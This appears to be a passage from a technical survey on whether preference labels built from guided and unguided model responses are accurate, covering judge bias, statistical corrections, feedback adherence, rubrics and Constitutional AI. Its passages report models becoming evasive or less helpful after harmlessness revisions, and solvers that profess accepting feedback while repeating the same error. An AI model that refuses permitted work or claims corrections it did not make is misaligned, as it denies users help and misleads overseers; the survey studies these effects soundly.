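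Some judges favour their own model family, but others don't. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B did the reverse. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were. *CAREBench* (2026) tested newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on child-safety responses and found modest leniency. Adding judges from other families has limited benefit because judges often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and was up to 12.8 points less accurate. However, the researchers picked that judge using the same pairs, which gave it an advantage.

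Judges can also be consistent while missing important changes. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims, some of which changed only the wording while others made the claim go beyond its evidence, such as by removing a hedge. Human annotators decided which edits altered the claim. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The judges assessed one claim at a time and might do better with both versions side by side. The result is still a concern for revisions, which may differ from their drafts by only a few important words.

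### When the judge writes its own criteria

Developers often try to make judges more careful by having them write a rubric for the prompt and check both responses against it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,147 response pairs with human preference labels. They selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was much longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions without seeing the responses.

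Seven models judging the pairs without a rubric agreed with the human label 39% to 57% of the time. This rose to 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves and 73% to 85% with the experts' rubrics. Judges would do better on ordinary pairs, since Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs to be misleading. But the gain from the experts' rubrics was at least 22 points for every model, so the models could apply good criteria much better than they could write them.

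Rubrics from five automatic methods left out 46% to 74% of the experts' criteria. In one example, a user asked what the savings on "120000 for 30 year" would be but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a 3% rate over one that asked for the rate.

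The danger is greater when the judge uses the same rubric that guided the generator. The generator can make up an interest rate while following the rubric, and if the judge approves the response, the developer counts the label as correct. The same can happen when a judge filters the pairs before training.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 judged 61.1% of RubricBench pairs correctly without a rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself. They then built a bank of criteria from about 35,000 human-labelled pairs by asking a model what distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one. With criteria from this bank, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8%, close to its 83.1% with the experts' rubrics. The training pairs came from one of the datasets behind RubricBench, so the criteria may partly reflect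 those annotators' tastes, even though Sun and colleagues removed overlapping examples. The method also needs a large set of human preferences, which labels assigned by construction are meant to replace.

### How many pairs are enough?

If evaluators prefer the guided response in a share *p* of *n* pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a result of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 percentage points either way with 500 pairs and 6.9 with 200. A result of 55% is therefore just outside the margin around chance with 500 pairs, but within it with 200. Splitting 500 pairs evenly between five types of prompt leaves 100 of each, with a margin of 9.8 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 385 pairs per type.

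The formula treats the pairs as independent. Ten pairs from one prompt contain less information than ten pairs from different prompts, because guidance that suits the prompt once will probably suit it again. For the same reason, Talukder and Haque based their margins on the 32 conversations in their human evaluation rather than the 1,144 individual ratings.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

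Random errors by a judge pull the result towards 50%. Suppose people prefer the guided response in a share *t* of pairs and the judge is right with probability *q*. The judge picks the guided response either correctly, when it is better, or mistakenly, when it is worse:

$$p = qt + (1-q)(1-t)$$

If the true preference is 70% and the judge is right 80% of the time, the measured result is 0.56 + 0.06, or 62%. Solving for *t* recovers the true figure:

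$$t = \frac{p + q - 1}{2q - 1} = \frac{0.62 + 0.8 - 1}{0.6} = 0.70$$

The correction also enlarges the margin of error, because it divides by 2*q* − 1. This happens even if the developer knows the judge's accuracy exactly, as the following figures assume for 500 pairs and a true preference of 70%.

| Judge's accuracy | Measured preference | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 4.0 points |
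| 90% | 66% | 5.2 points |
| 80% | 62% | 7.1 points |
| 70% | 58% | 10.8 points |
| 60% | 54% | 21.8 points |

This formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of everything else about the pair, including which response is better. That is doubtful for guided responses. Suppose guidance makes responses longer without improving them, so the true preference for guided responses is 50%, and the judge likes length. The judge might be right 90% of the time when the guided response is better but only 60% of the time when the unguided one is. The measured preference is then 65%. Putting the judge's average accuracy of 75% into the formula raises this to 80%, which is further from the truth.

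Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a version with separate rates, which statisticians developed in 1978 for disease screening:

$$t = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $q_1$ is the judge's accuracy when people prefer the guided response, and $q_0$ is its accuracy when they prefer the unguided one. In the example, the formula gives (0.65 + 0.6 − 1)/0.5, or 50%, which is correct.

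The two-rate formula still assumes that the rates are the same in the pairs used to measure them and the pairs under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correction can increase the error when the rates differ. Two judges marked answers to biology exam questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' uncorrected marks put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma 3 about 22 points behind according to one judge and 33 according to the other. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns against applying a judge's error rates from one system to another. A developer should therefore measure the rates on pairs made with the same guidance and from the same kinds of prompts as the pairs under test.

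This requires human labels, so the judge may not be worth using. Suppose people label 200 pairs and prefer the guided response in 70% of them. The margin of error is 6.4 points. If the developer instead uses those labels only to measure the error rates of a judge that is right 80% of the time, the margin is about 9 points, no matter how many more pairs the judge assesses. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that errs equally in both directions must be right at least 85% of the time before this approach can give a smaller margin than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

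A better option for most developers is prediction-powered inference, which keeps the human result and uses the judge only to refine it:

$$t = t_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the share of human-labelled pairs in which people prefer the guided response. The two judge figures are the shares in which the judge prefers it, one for the remaining pairs and one for the human-labelled pairs. If the judge is equally biased towards guided responses in both groups, the bias cancels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the two-rate correction gave almost useless intervals, 76 to 96 points wide, while prediction-powered inference gave intervals of 35 to 44 points from the same data. The version Fiedler tested sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a poor judge, λ shrinks towards zero and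 the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone.

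## Do models carry out the guidance they are given?

Guidance can't improve a response if the model ignores it, and a model that ignores it in 30% of pairs limits label accuracy to 85%. Researchers can measure adherence separately by choosing tasks where it is easy to see in the response, such as correcting an answer or including a required word.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested how well models follow feedback under near-ideal conditions. A solver model attempts a question with a known answer. If it gets the question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini reads the attempt alongside the correct answer, plus a worked solution where the dataset has one, and writes feedback on the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver then tries again with all its past attempts and feedback in its input, for up to ten rounds. In one example, a man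 with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more, and the solver subtracts the 2 from 58 instead of from 35. After receiving feedback on this mistake, it gives the right answer, 33, on its next attempt.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking (long reasoning before the answer). The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multi-subject multiple-choice exams (MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), multiplication of five-digit numbers, and the same multiplication in base 16.

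Jiang and colleagues compared each solver with a target, the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback. The target is below 100% where the feedback was faulty. Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no solver got above 20% in base 16, where following the feedback requires arithmetic unlike what the model usually does.

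The solvers used much of the feedback. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

To find out why some problems stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify Claude's remaining errors. In a sample, its classifications matched those of human annotators 96% of the time. Most of the errors came from what the researchers call feedback resistance, where the solver fails to use clear and accurate feedback.

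| Task | Errors due to resistance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Poor feedback explained most of the other errors, and its share was never more than 30.8%.

These percentages cover only the problems still unsolved after ten rounds, so they don't mean that Claude ignores most feedback. Some are also based on very few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, and 85.7% would match six errors out of seven.

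When a model repeats a answer after feedback, it can also be hard to tell whether the model resisted the feedback or the feedback was poor. In one of the researchers' examples of resistance, Llama 4 Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answers wheat. The feedback hints that the answer is another cereal but gives no fact that would identify it, and Scout answers wheat again. Histories of that revolution usually start with Norman Borlaug's wheat, so the answer key may be wrong and Scout may have been right to keep its answer.

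The multiple-choice tasks give firmer evidence because the quality of the feedback hardly matters there. Solvers get another round of feedback only when their last answer was wrong, so with four options they could find the right one by elimination in at most four attempts. Instead, they often kept returning to the same one or two options.

### What predicts resistance

Jiang and colleagues ruled out several possible causes of this resistance. Presenting the exchange as a conversation rather than a single prompt made little difference. Familiarity with the subject, which they estimated from Wikipedia page views, had no consistent relation to accuracy. Harder calculations did not produce more resistance, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The three Llama models also often failed on different questions. Of the problems that at least one of them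 failed, all three failed 36% on AIME and under 1% on five-digit multiplication.

Confidence does seem to matter, depending on how it is measured. Semantic entropy predicted how much the solver would improve, but the probability it gave to the words of its first answer did not. To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to the same question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups. When nearly all the samples agree, the solver tends to improve less from feedback.

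A solver's stated acceptance of feedback is a poor guide to whether it will correct its mistake. More than 95% of the time, solvers' responses expressed understanding of the feedback and willingness to change the answer, yet many solvers repeated the mistake. A revision that opens with "You're right, here is the corrected version" may therefore contain the same error as the draft, in which case the pair's preference label is no better than chance on correctness.

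The researchers also tried to stop the solver from repeating its answers. Making the sampling more random in each round barely helped. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

All these solvers date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably make fewer errors. They could still fail to correct the remaining errors when given feedback, since those are likely to be the ones they make consistently.

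### What a second attempt achieves by itself

A solver's second attempt may succeed because of the feedback or only because it is another try. An unguided baseline, in which the same model revises the same draft without feedback, distinguishes these explanations.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) made this comparison. It started with 500 difficult user queries, many about programming or mathematics, and responses by OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then made four corrupted versions of each response. The errors were reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out an essential detail, substituting a wrong name or number, and inverting a condition. An omission could turn a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. Gemini also wrote short, casual complaints like those a user might type,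 at three levels of detail.

Gemini 3 Flash itself and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, each revised the 2,000 corrupted responses with and without a complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the correct fix, then judged whether each revision had fixed the error. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

| Feedback given with the draft | Errors fixed, Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed, Qwen3-8B |
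|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the response is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a subset of 400 responses. For Qwen, the paper's text gives different figures (42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it), but the figures in the table match the averages of the paper's results for the four kinds of error.

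Gemini fixed 86.3% of the errors in the drafts without feedback and 95.6% with it, so feedback added 9.3 points. Comparing the guided revisions only with the drafts would credit feedback with the full 95.6%. For Qwen, feedback added 31.6 points, mostly because Qwen left more errors unfixed without it. Feedback cut the errors that remained by about 68% for Gemini (from 13.7% to 4.4%) and 62% for Qwen (from 50.8% to 19.2%).

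A smaller test of GPT-OSS-20B, on about 400 responses, suggests that adherence doesn't simply rise with model size. The model fixed 48.5% of errors without feedback, almost the same as Qwen, but only 54.7% with feedback.

How much the baseline matters for a label depends on the other response in the pair. If the developer marks the guided revision as chosen and the draft as rejected, the revision is better on that point whether the feedback or the second attempt fixed the error. If the rejected response is an unguided revision, only the feedback's contribution counts. In 205 of Gemini's 2,000 pairs of revisions, only the guided one fixed the error, and the overall rates imply that only the unguided one did in about 19. In the remaining 1,776 pairs, both succeeded or both failed, so the better response depends on other qualities. If the guided revision were better in half of those pairs, about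 55% of the labels would be right.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They first had Gemini 3 Flash remove complaints that concerned only one user, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to anyone else who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. This suggests that real user feedback often applies only to the person who gave it, as in the example of the cake recipe without walnuts.

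On the complaints that passed this filter, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are much less certain than those for planted errors, because the judge agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24) and a complaint like "that is incorrect" doesn't establish what a correct response would contain. The gains are large enough that feedback probably helped, but their exact size is unreliable.

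### Errors that models miss unaided

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) was one of several papers to question whether models could improve their answers without outside feedback. Gemini's 86.3% shows that unguided revision can now repair many errors. It doesn't refute the older claim, though, because these errors were planted in another model's response rather than produced by Gemini's own reasoning, and some would have contradicted the text around them. A model whose error comes from something false it learned in training is likely to check its answer against the same falsehood.

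A judge also tended to overlook the errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which only the guided revision had fixed the planted error, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better, this time without giving it the fix. It picked the corrected response in 80.8% of these cases when Qwen had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had. The researchers suggest that a judge has trouble with the same errors that a similar model cannot find. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix without feedback and 72.2% of the time on errors it needed feedback to fix.

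The researchers speculate that feedback contains information missing from the models' weights, but that can't be the whole explanation for planted errors. The judge preferred the original o3 responses to the corrupted versions at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error, so it could evidently recognize most of the errors when little else had changed. Two separate revisions differ in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that unguided revisions contained more stylistic changes, which seemed to sway the judge.

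With the real complaints, the judge preferred the revision labeled as resolving the issue in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. These labels were unreliable, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts. Human preferences could have shown which verdicts were correct, but in a small trial, people found the long, technical responses too difficult to compare.

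### Many instructions at once

A complaint usually involves one change, but a rubric may contain a dozen or more requirements, and models miss some of them as the number grows. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that as the number of instructions rose, a model's success rate on individual instructions stayed fairly stable, while the share of responses that followed all of them fell steadily.

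A model can follow each instruction reliably and still rarely follow all of them when there are many. If it follows each instruction 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of ten instructions in $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of its responses, and all of eighty in under 2%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on short essays with 10 to 160 rules, such as an exact first word, a fixed number of paragraphs and a list of forbidden words. By 80 rules, none of the models produced essays that obeyed every rule, however the list was formatted. The essays may have followed most of the rules, since a model that broke only one rule in twenty would also produce hardly any perfect essays. A guided response that follows 76 rules out of 80 may still be much better than an unguided one.

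Instructions can also interfere with each other, and then the arithmetic overestimates compliance. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 followed a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only instruction. When five other instructions were added, the rates dropped to 20% and 2%. If evaluators cared most about that limit in a rubric, following the other five instructions would not make the label correct.

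In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to measure how many rules a model can follow at once. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. It could follow about half as many when the text was as dense with replacements as possible. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and replacing words is unlike following advice such as "be tactful", so the number doesn't apply directly to a rubric.

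Stronger models can follow more instructions, but they still have limits. According to Kutomanov's review of earlier work, the best of 20 models in a 2025 test called IFScale included 68% of 500 required words in a business report. Some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly, while other models declined gradually from the start. On AdvancedIF, where experts wrote up to 20 criteria for each conversation, GPT-5 met all of them in 77.9% of cases. A constitution of about ten statements, like those given to character-training teachers, is short by comparison.

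Models can struggle to follow even a short list of instructions when a conversation is long. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov also describes, models had to follow constraints over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In an older test, repeating the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points on average, so part of the difficulty is finding instructions that appeared much earlier.

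Measured adherence also depends on the checking method. In an experiment with ten instructions, a judge model rated 65.7% of responses as following all ten, but a program that checked each instruction passed only 21.3%. A developer who uses a judge model to check guided responses against a long rubric could therefore overestimate adherence by a factor of about three.

When two instructions contradict each other, the model has to decide which to drop, and it may drop the one evaluators wanted. For example, a rubric might ask for a brief answer that also includes every exception to a rule. A later instruction can replace an earlier one, at least for a while. When SEQUOR changed a constraint partway through a conversation, compliance returned to its initial level but then declined faster than before.

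Guidance can also conflict with the task. Kutomanov reports that in a 2026 experiment by Mittal, a formatting requirement lowered one model's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

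## Do people and judges prefer the guided response?

A model can fully follow its guidance and still write a response that evaluators like no better than an unguided one. The most direct test of their preferences uses complaints from real conversations, in which users indicated what was wrong with a response.

### Complaints turned into guidance

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to flag messages in which users seemed satisfied or dissatisfied with the previous response. The messages came from 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in about 9% of the conversations. In a sample that people annotated, half of the dissatisfaction was expressed as a request for a revision, and another 19% concerned factual errors.

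GPT-4o then summarized what each dissatisfied user wanted, such as short and direct answers. A model received this summary as guidance in its system prompt, along with the conversation up to the disappointing response, and wrote a new response that Shi and colleagues labelled as chosen. In one version of the dataset, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response, and the rejected response was the ChatGPT response the user had complained about. In the other version, a smaller model (Phi 3, Qwen 2 or Llama 3) wrote the chosen response with the summary and the rejected response without it.

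The researchers used GPT-4o to judge 500 pairs of responses. When given only the conversation and the two responses, it often favoured the unguided one. When also given the user's preferences as a checklist, it favoured the guided response in over 70% of pairs where GPT-4o had written it, but in only about 50% where a smaller model had.

The judge confirmed only about half of the smaller models' labels. Because the judge could also call a tie, 50% doesn't mean that the guidance had no effect.

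Shi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o is easier to steer than the smaller models. That may well be true, but the 70% and the 50% come from different comparisons. GPT-4o's guided responses were compared with responses that had already dissatisfied a user, which a capable model could often improve on without guidance. The smaller models' guided responses were compared with new attempts by the same model. The 50% is therefore the better indication of the effect of guidance itself, at least for small models from 2024.

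### What the checklist changes

The checklist contained the same preferences that had guided the response, so the judge was largely checking whether the response followed them, although it was also instructed to consider other qualities. GPT-4o had also written the summaries, so any complaint it misread would distort both the guidance and the checklist. When people checked a sample, 83% of GPT-4o's dissatisfaction flags were correct, so some of the flagged messages were not complaints.

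To test the judge, Shi and colleagues had six annotators make the same checklist-guided comparisons in 200 conversations. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 57.14% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (63.27%). Because ties were allowed, chance agreement was lower than 50%, and the reported kappa values (0.37 and 0.44) imply that it was about a third. However, the annotators, like GPT-4o, relied on the summaries, and the users who had complained never saw the new responses.

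Shi and colleagues then discarded the smaller models' pairs that the judge had not confirmed. The final dataset has 20,281 pairs from GPT-4o, 11,509 from Qwen 2, 10,659 from Llama 3 and 9,194 from Phi 3. If every model started with the same conversations, the filter kept 57% of Qwen 2's pairs, 53% of Llama 3's and 45% of Phi 3's. They did not filter GPT-4o's pairs, so up to about 6,000 of those may have labels that the judge would not have confirmed.

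The researchers trained each small model to imitate the chosen responses and then applied DPO to the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on pairs of unguided responses to other prompts, from the UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4o chose the better response in each of these pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a general benchmark.

| Model | Before training | GPT-4o's responses: guided pairs | GPT-4o's responses: judged pairs | Own responses: guided pairs | Own responses: judged pairs |
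|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 42.6% | 38.3% |

Guided pairs did better in five of the six comparisons, usually by about two points. Without the length correction, they did better in only three. These results show that the guided pairs were useful training data, but they are weak evidence of label accuracy. The prompts differed between the datasets, and the pairs from the models' own responses had already passed a judge's filter. A small model can also improve by imitating GPT-4o's writing, regardless of how the other response is labeled.

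### A complaint compared with a fresh attempt

The GPT-4o version of WildFeedback doesn't compare guided and unguided responses from the same model, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) does. GPT-4o mini responded to requests that had led to complaints. In one condition it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the original response and the complaint. A reward model then scored the responses, with and without the complaint in its input. These are the win rates for conversations from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly try out and compare chatbots.

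| Comparison | Complaint shown to the reward model | Complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Guided response beats the original | 89% | 61% |
| Fresh attempt beats the original | 81% | 86% |
| Guided response beats the fresh attempt | 48% | 19% |

The guided response did very well against the original, but a new response from the same model, generated without the complaint, did nearly as well. In direct comparisons between the two, the guided response won slightly less than half the time, even with the complaint shown. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildChat.

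The 19% figure applies when a developer marks the guided response as chosen and stores the pair with the plain request. By this reward model's scores, about four in five of those labels would be wrong.

The guidance itself may be better than this suggests. The guided response was a reply to a complaint, so it may have contained only the requested change, or opened with an apology that made no sense without the complaint. It also built on a weak draft, often by the 2023 model Vicuna-13B, while the fresh attempt was written without a draft. A complaint could help a model repair a draft even if starting again would work better.

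The reward model may also have missed real improvements, as the judges that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested often did. But a response that satisfies one user's complaint, like the cake recipe without walnuts, may suit the plain request less well.

### Personalized responses from newer models

Human ratings of more recent models are not much more encouraging. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared responses adapted to a user with generic responses from the same model. People rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones (3 or less on a scale where 3 meant no difference). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but their average ratings were only slightly above 3. Personalization made the responses of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse on average.

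If a developer had labelled every personalized response as chosen, people would have agreed with about 45% of the labels. Some of the other pairs were ties, so not all the remaining labels would have been wrong.

Every judge model in the study rated personalization more highly than people did. The best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with human ratings, and open-weight judges did much worse. The judges in Talukder and Haque's test of hints erred in the opposite direction, so a developer can't assume judges always overrate personalized responses.

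### When stronger guidance stops helping

Personalization is one kind of guidance, and its failures might come from poor information about the user. *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering* (Levonian, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead varied how strongly the prompt pushed the model to use the same information. The study used 51 math questions that students had posted on an online learning platform, such as "what is monomial". For each question, a search program picked a section of an algebra textbook, and GPT-3.5 wrote three responses.

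All three prompts told the model to act as an encouraging mathematics tutor for a 13-year-old in Ghana. The "no guidance" prompt contained only this instruction. The "low guidance" prompt added the textbook section and said its examples and language might be helpful, but only if relevant. The "high guidance" prompt told the model to use the section's examples and language.

Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the responses from best to worst, with three or four people ranking each set in random order. They preferred low guidance to both high guidance and no guidance, whose rankings were statistically indistinguishable. These rankings do not support labelling every high-guidance response as better than the one without the textbook.

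Evaluators found more textbook content in the high-guidance responses than in the others, so adherence to the instructions rose, but preference did not improve. People preferred the low-guidance responses even though these did not contain significantly more textbook content than responses written without the textbook.

Only a third of the sections contained even a partial answer to the student's question, so low guidance may have helped by letting the model ignore irrelevant ones. But Levonian and colleagues found no significant relationship between a section's relevance and the rankings. Perhaps the optional wording changed the tone or structure of the responses in a way people liked, but they did not test this.

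The study was small and used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The evaluators were not students. They saw the textbook section on the same page where they ranked the responses, so they could have noticed which responses borrowed from it. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that pairs with more strongly guided responses have more accurate labels.

In medicine, guidance can improve one quality of a response without improving the others. In *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control*, doctors and nurses scored responses to hospital scenarios. A structured prompt raised the overall score slightly, mainly because the responses gave better evidence. It did not significantly improve coherence, conciseness, usefulness or how easily staff could act on the advice. The guided response might therefore appeal to someone checking the sources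 but might seem no different to a nurse who needs to know what to do next.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness across revisions

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had measured a trade-off of this kind in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. The model criticized its response according to a principle, then rewrote it. It repeated this up to four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

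In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first response recommends an app. After a critique on the grounds of the neighbour's privacy, the revised response advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

Three reward models scored the drafts and revisions. One was trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, one on comparisons of helpfulness, and one on both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision, but the helpfulness score fell. A developer who labelled each revision as better than the draft would probably be right more often about harmlessness than about helpfulness.

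The combined score rose on prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, where the drafts contained plenty for a revision to remove. Drafts answering ordinary requests usually contain little harm, so the same procedure could make them less helpful for almost no benefit. Bai and colleagues trained a model to imitate the revisions, then had a judge compare pairs of its responses, rather than labeling each revision as preferred to its draft.

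The gains in harmlessness from later revisions are also less certain than those from the first. Bai and colleagues warned that their reward models predicted human preference less reliably at high scores. When they read the responses, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, while the benefit of further revisions was less obvious.

The detail of the guidance seemed to matter little for large models. Asking directly for a less harmful revision worked about as well as asking for a critique first. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness score either. Most of the improvement may have come from the general request to remove harm.

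### Whose preference does the label record?

The results differ partly because the tests use different evaluators. In WildFeedback, the judge's preferences changed when it was given what the user wanted. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, hiding the complaint lowered the guided response's win rate from 48% to 19%. An evaluator who sees the complaint can judge whether the response suits the person who complained, while one who doesn't can only judge whether it suits someone who makes the same request.

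Suppose 30% of the people who ask for an explanation of a tax rule want a short one. They would prefer a shortened response to the original 90% of the time, while the other 70% of people would prefer it only 25% of the time. The share of all askers who prefer the shortened response is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.445$$

A label favouring the shortened response is then 90% accurate for the people who wanted brevity but only 44.5% accurate for everyone who asks. Collecting more complaints won't reveal the problem, because people who liked the longer explanation have no reason to complain. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in only 5,447, and most conversations contained no sign of either.

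The test set was meant to represent the majority of users. To build it, the researchers sorted prompts and preferences into 70 groups of similar cases, took the ten most typical preferences from each, and removed duplicates and nonsensical tasks, which left 540 cases. This method avoids unusual demands, but it selects the most common preferences among people who complained, and those people may be a minority of users.

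On this test set, Llama 3 trained on GPT-4o's guided pairs beat the version trained on judged pairs 45.5% to 38.8% when the judge had no checklist. That 6.7-point lead could be due to chance, since the margin of error with 540 cases is about 7.7 points. When the judge had the checklist, the model trained on guided pairs won 50.8% of the time. The advantage is less convincing when the judge doesn't know what the user asked for, even on a test set chosen for common preferences.

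Developers also don't always want to satisfy users' preferences. *WildReward* (2026) found negative feedback in about 17% of a sample of follow-up messages from WildChat, but some of it was unjustified, such as a complaint about a correct refusal. Liu and colleagues noticed users praising a model for answering inappropriate requests. Shi and colleagues therefore told the models to keep their guided responses safe, whatever the user preferred. For inappropriate requests, the chosen response reflects the developer's wishes more than the user's.

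Instructions to evaluators can also change the label. Anthropic had earlier asked workers to choose the more harmless response, which probably encouraged evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For *Constitutional AI*, the company told workers to prefer a thoughtful explanation over an evasion when both were equally harmless. Its two older kinds of model then differed much less in harmlessness than in the earlier tests. Bai and colleagues suspected the new instructions were the reason, although they had also changed suppliers of workers.

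Differences between evaluators make the label uncertain only when they disagree about which response is better. In the infection-control study, doctors gave an average score of 38.83 and nurses gave 32.06. If doctors score every response higher by the same amount, both groups will still pick the same winner from a pair.

The right evaluators for the tutoring responses depend on the purpose. Educators can judge whether an explanation is correct, and students whether they like it. But as Levonian and colleagues point out, the response that is best for teaching may not be the one a student prefers at the time. A developer who wants a tutor that helps students learn would need labels that reflect how much students learned, which neither group's rankings measure directly.

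## What does a reward model learn from guided pairs?

A reward model is trained only on prompts, responses and labels and is never given the guidance, so what it learns depends on which responses are labeled chosen and which are labeled rejected. For an idealized reward model, the exact score of each response can be calculated.

### A score for resembling guided responses

Suppose, for a prompt *x*, the chosen response comes from a distribution $p_+(y \mid x)$ and the rejected response comes independently from $p_-(y \mid x)$. In the simplest design, $p_+$ is the model with guidance and $p_-$ is the same model without it. RLCD uses the model with a positive prompt for $p_+$ and with a negative prompt for $p_-$.

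Take two particular responses, *a* and *b*. A pair with *a* chosen and *b* rejected occurs with probability $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and a pair with the labels the other way round occurs with probability $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. Among all the pairs that contain both responses, *a* is the chosen one in a share

$$\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b) + p_+(b)\,p_-(a)}$$

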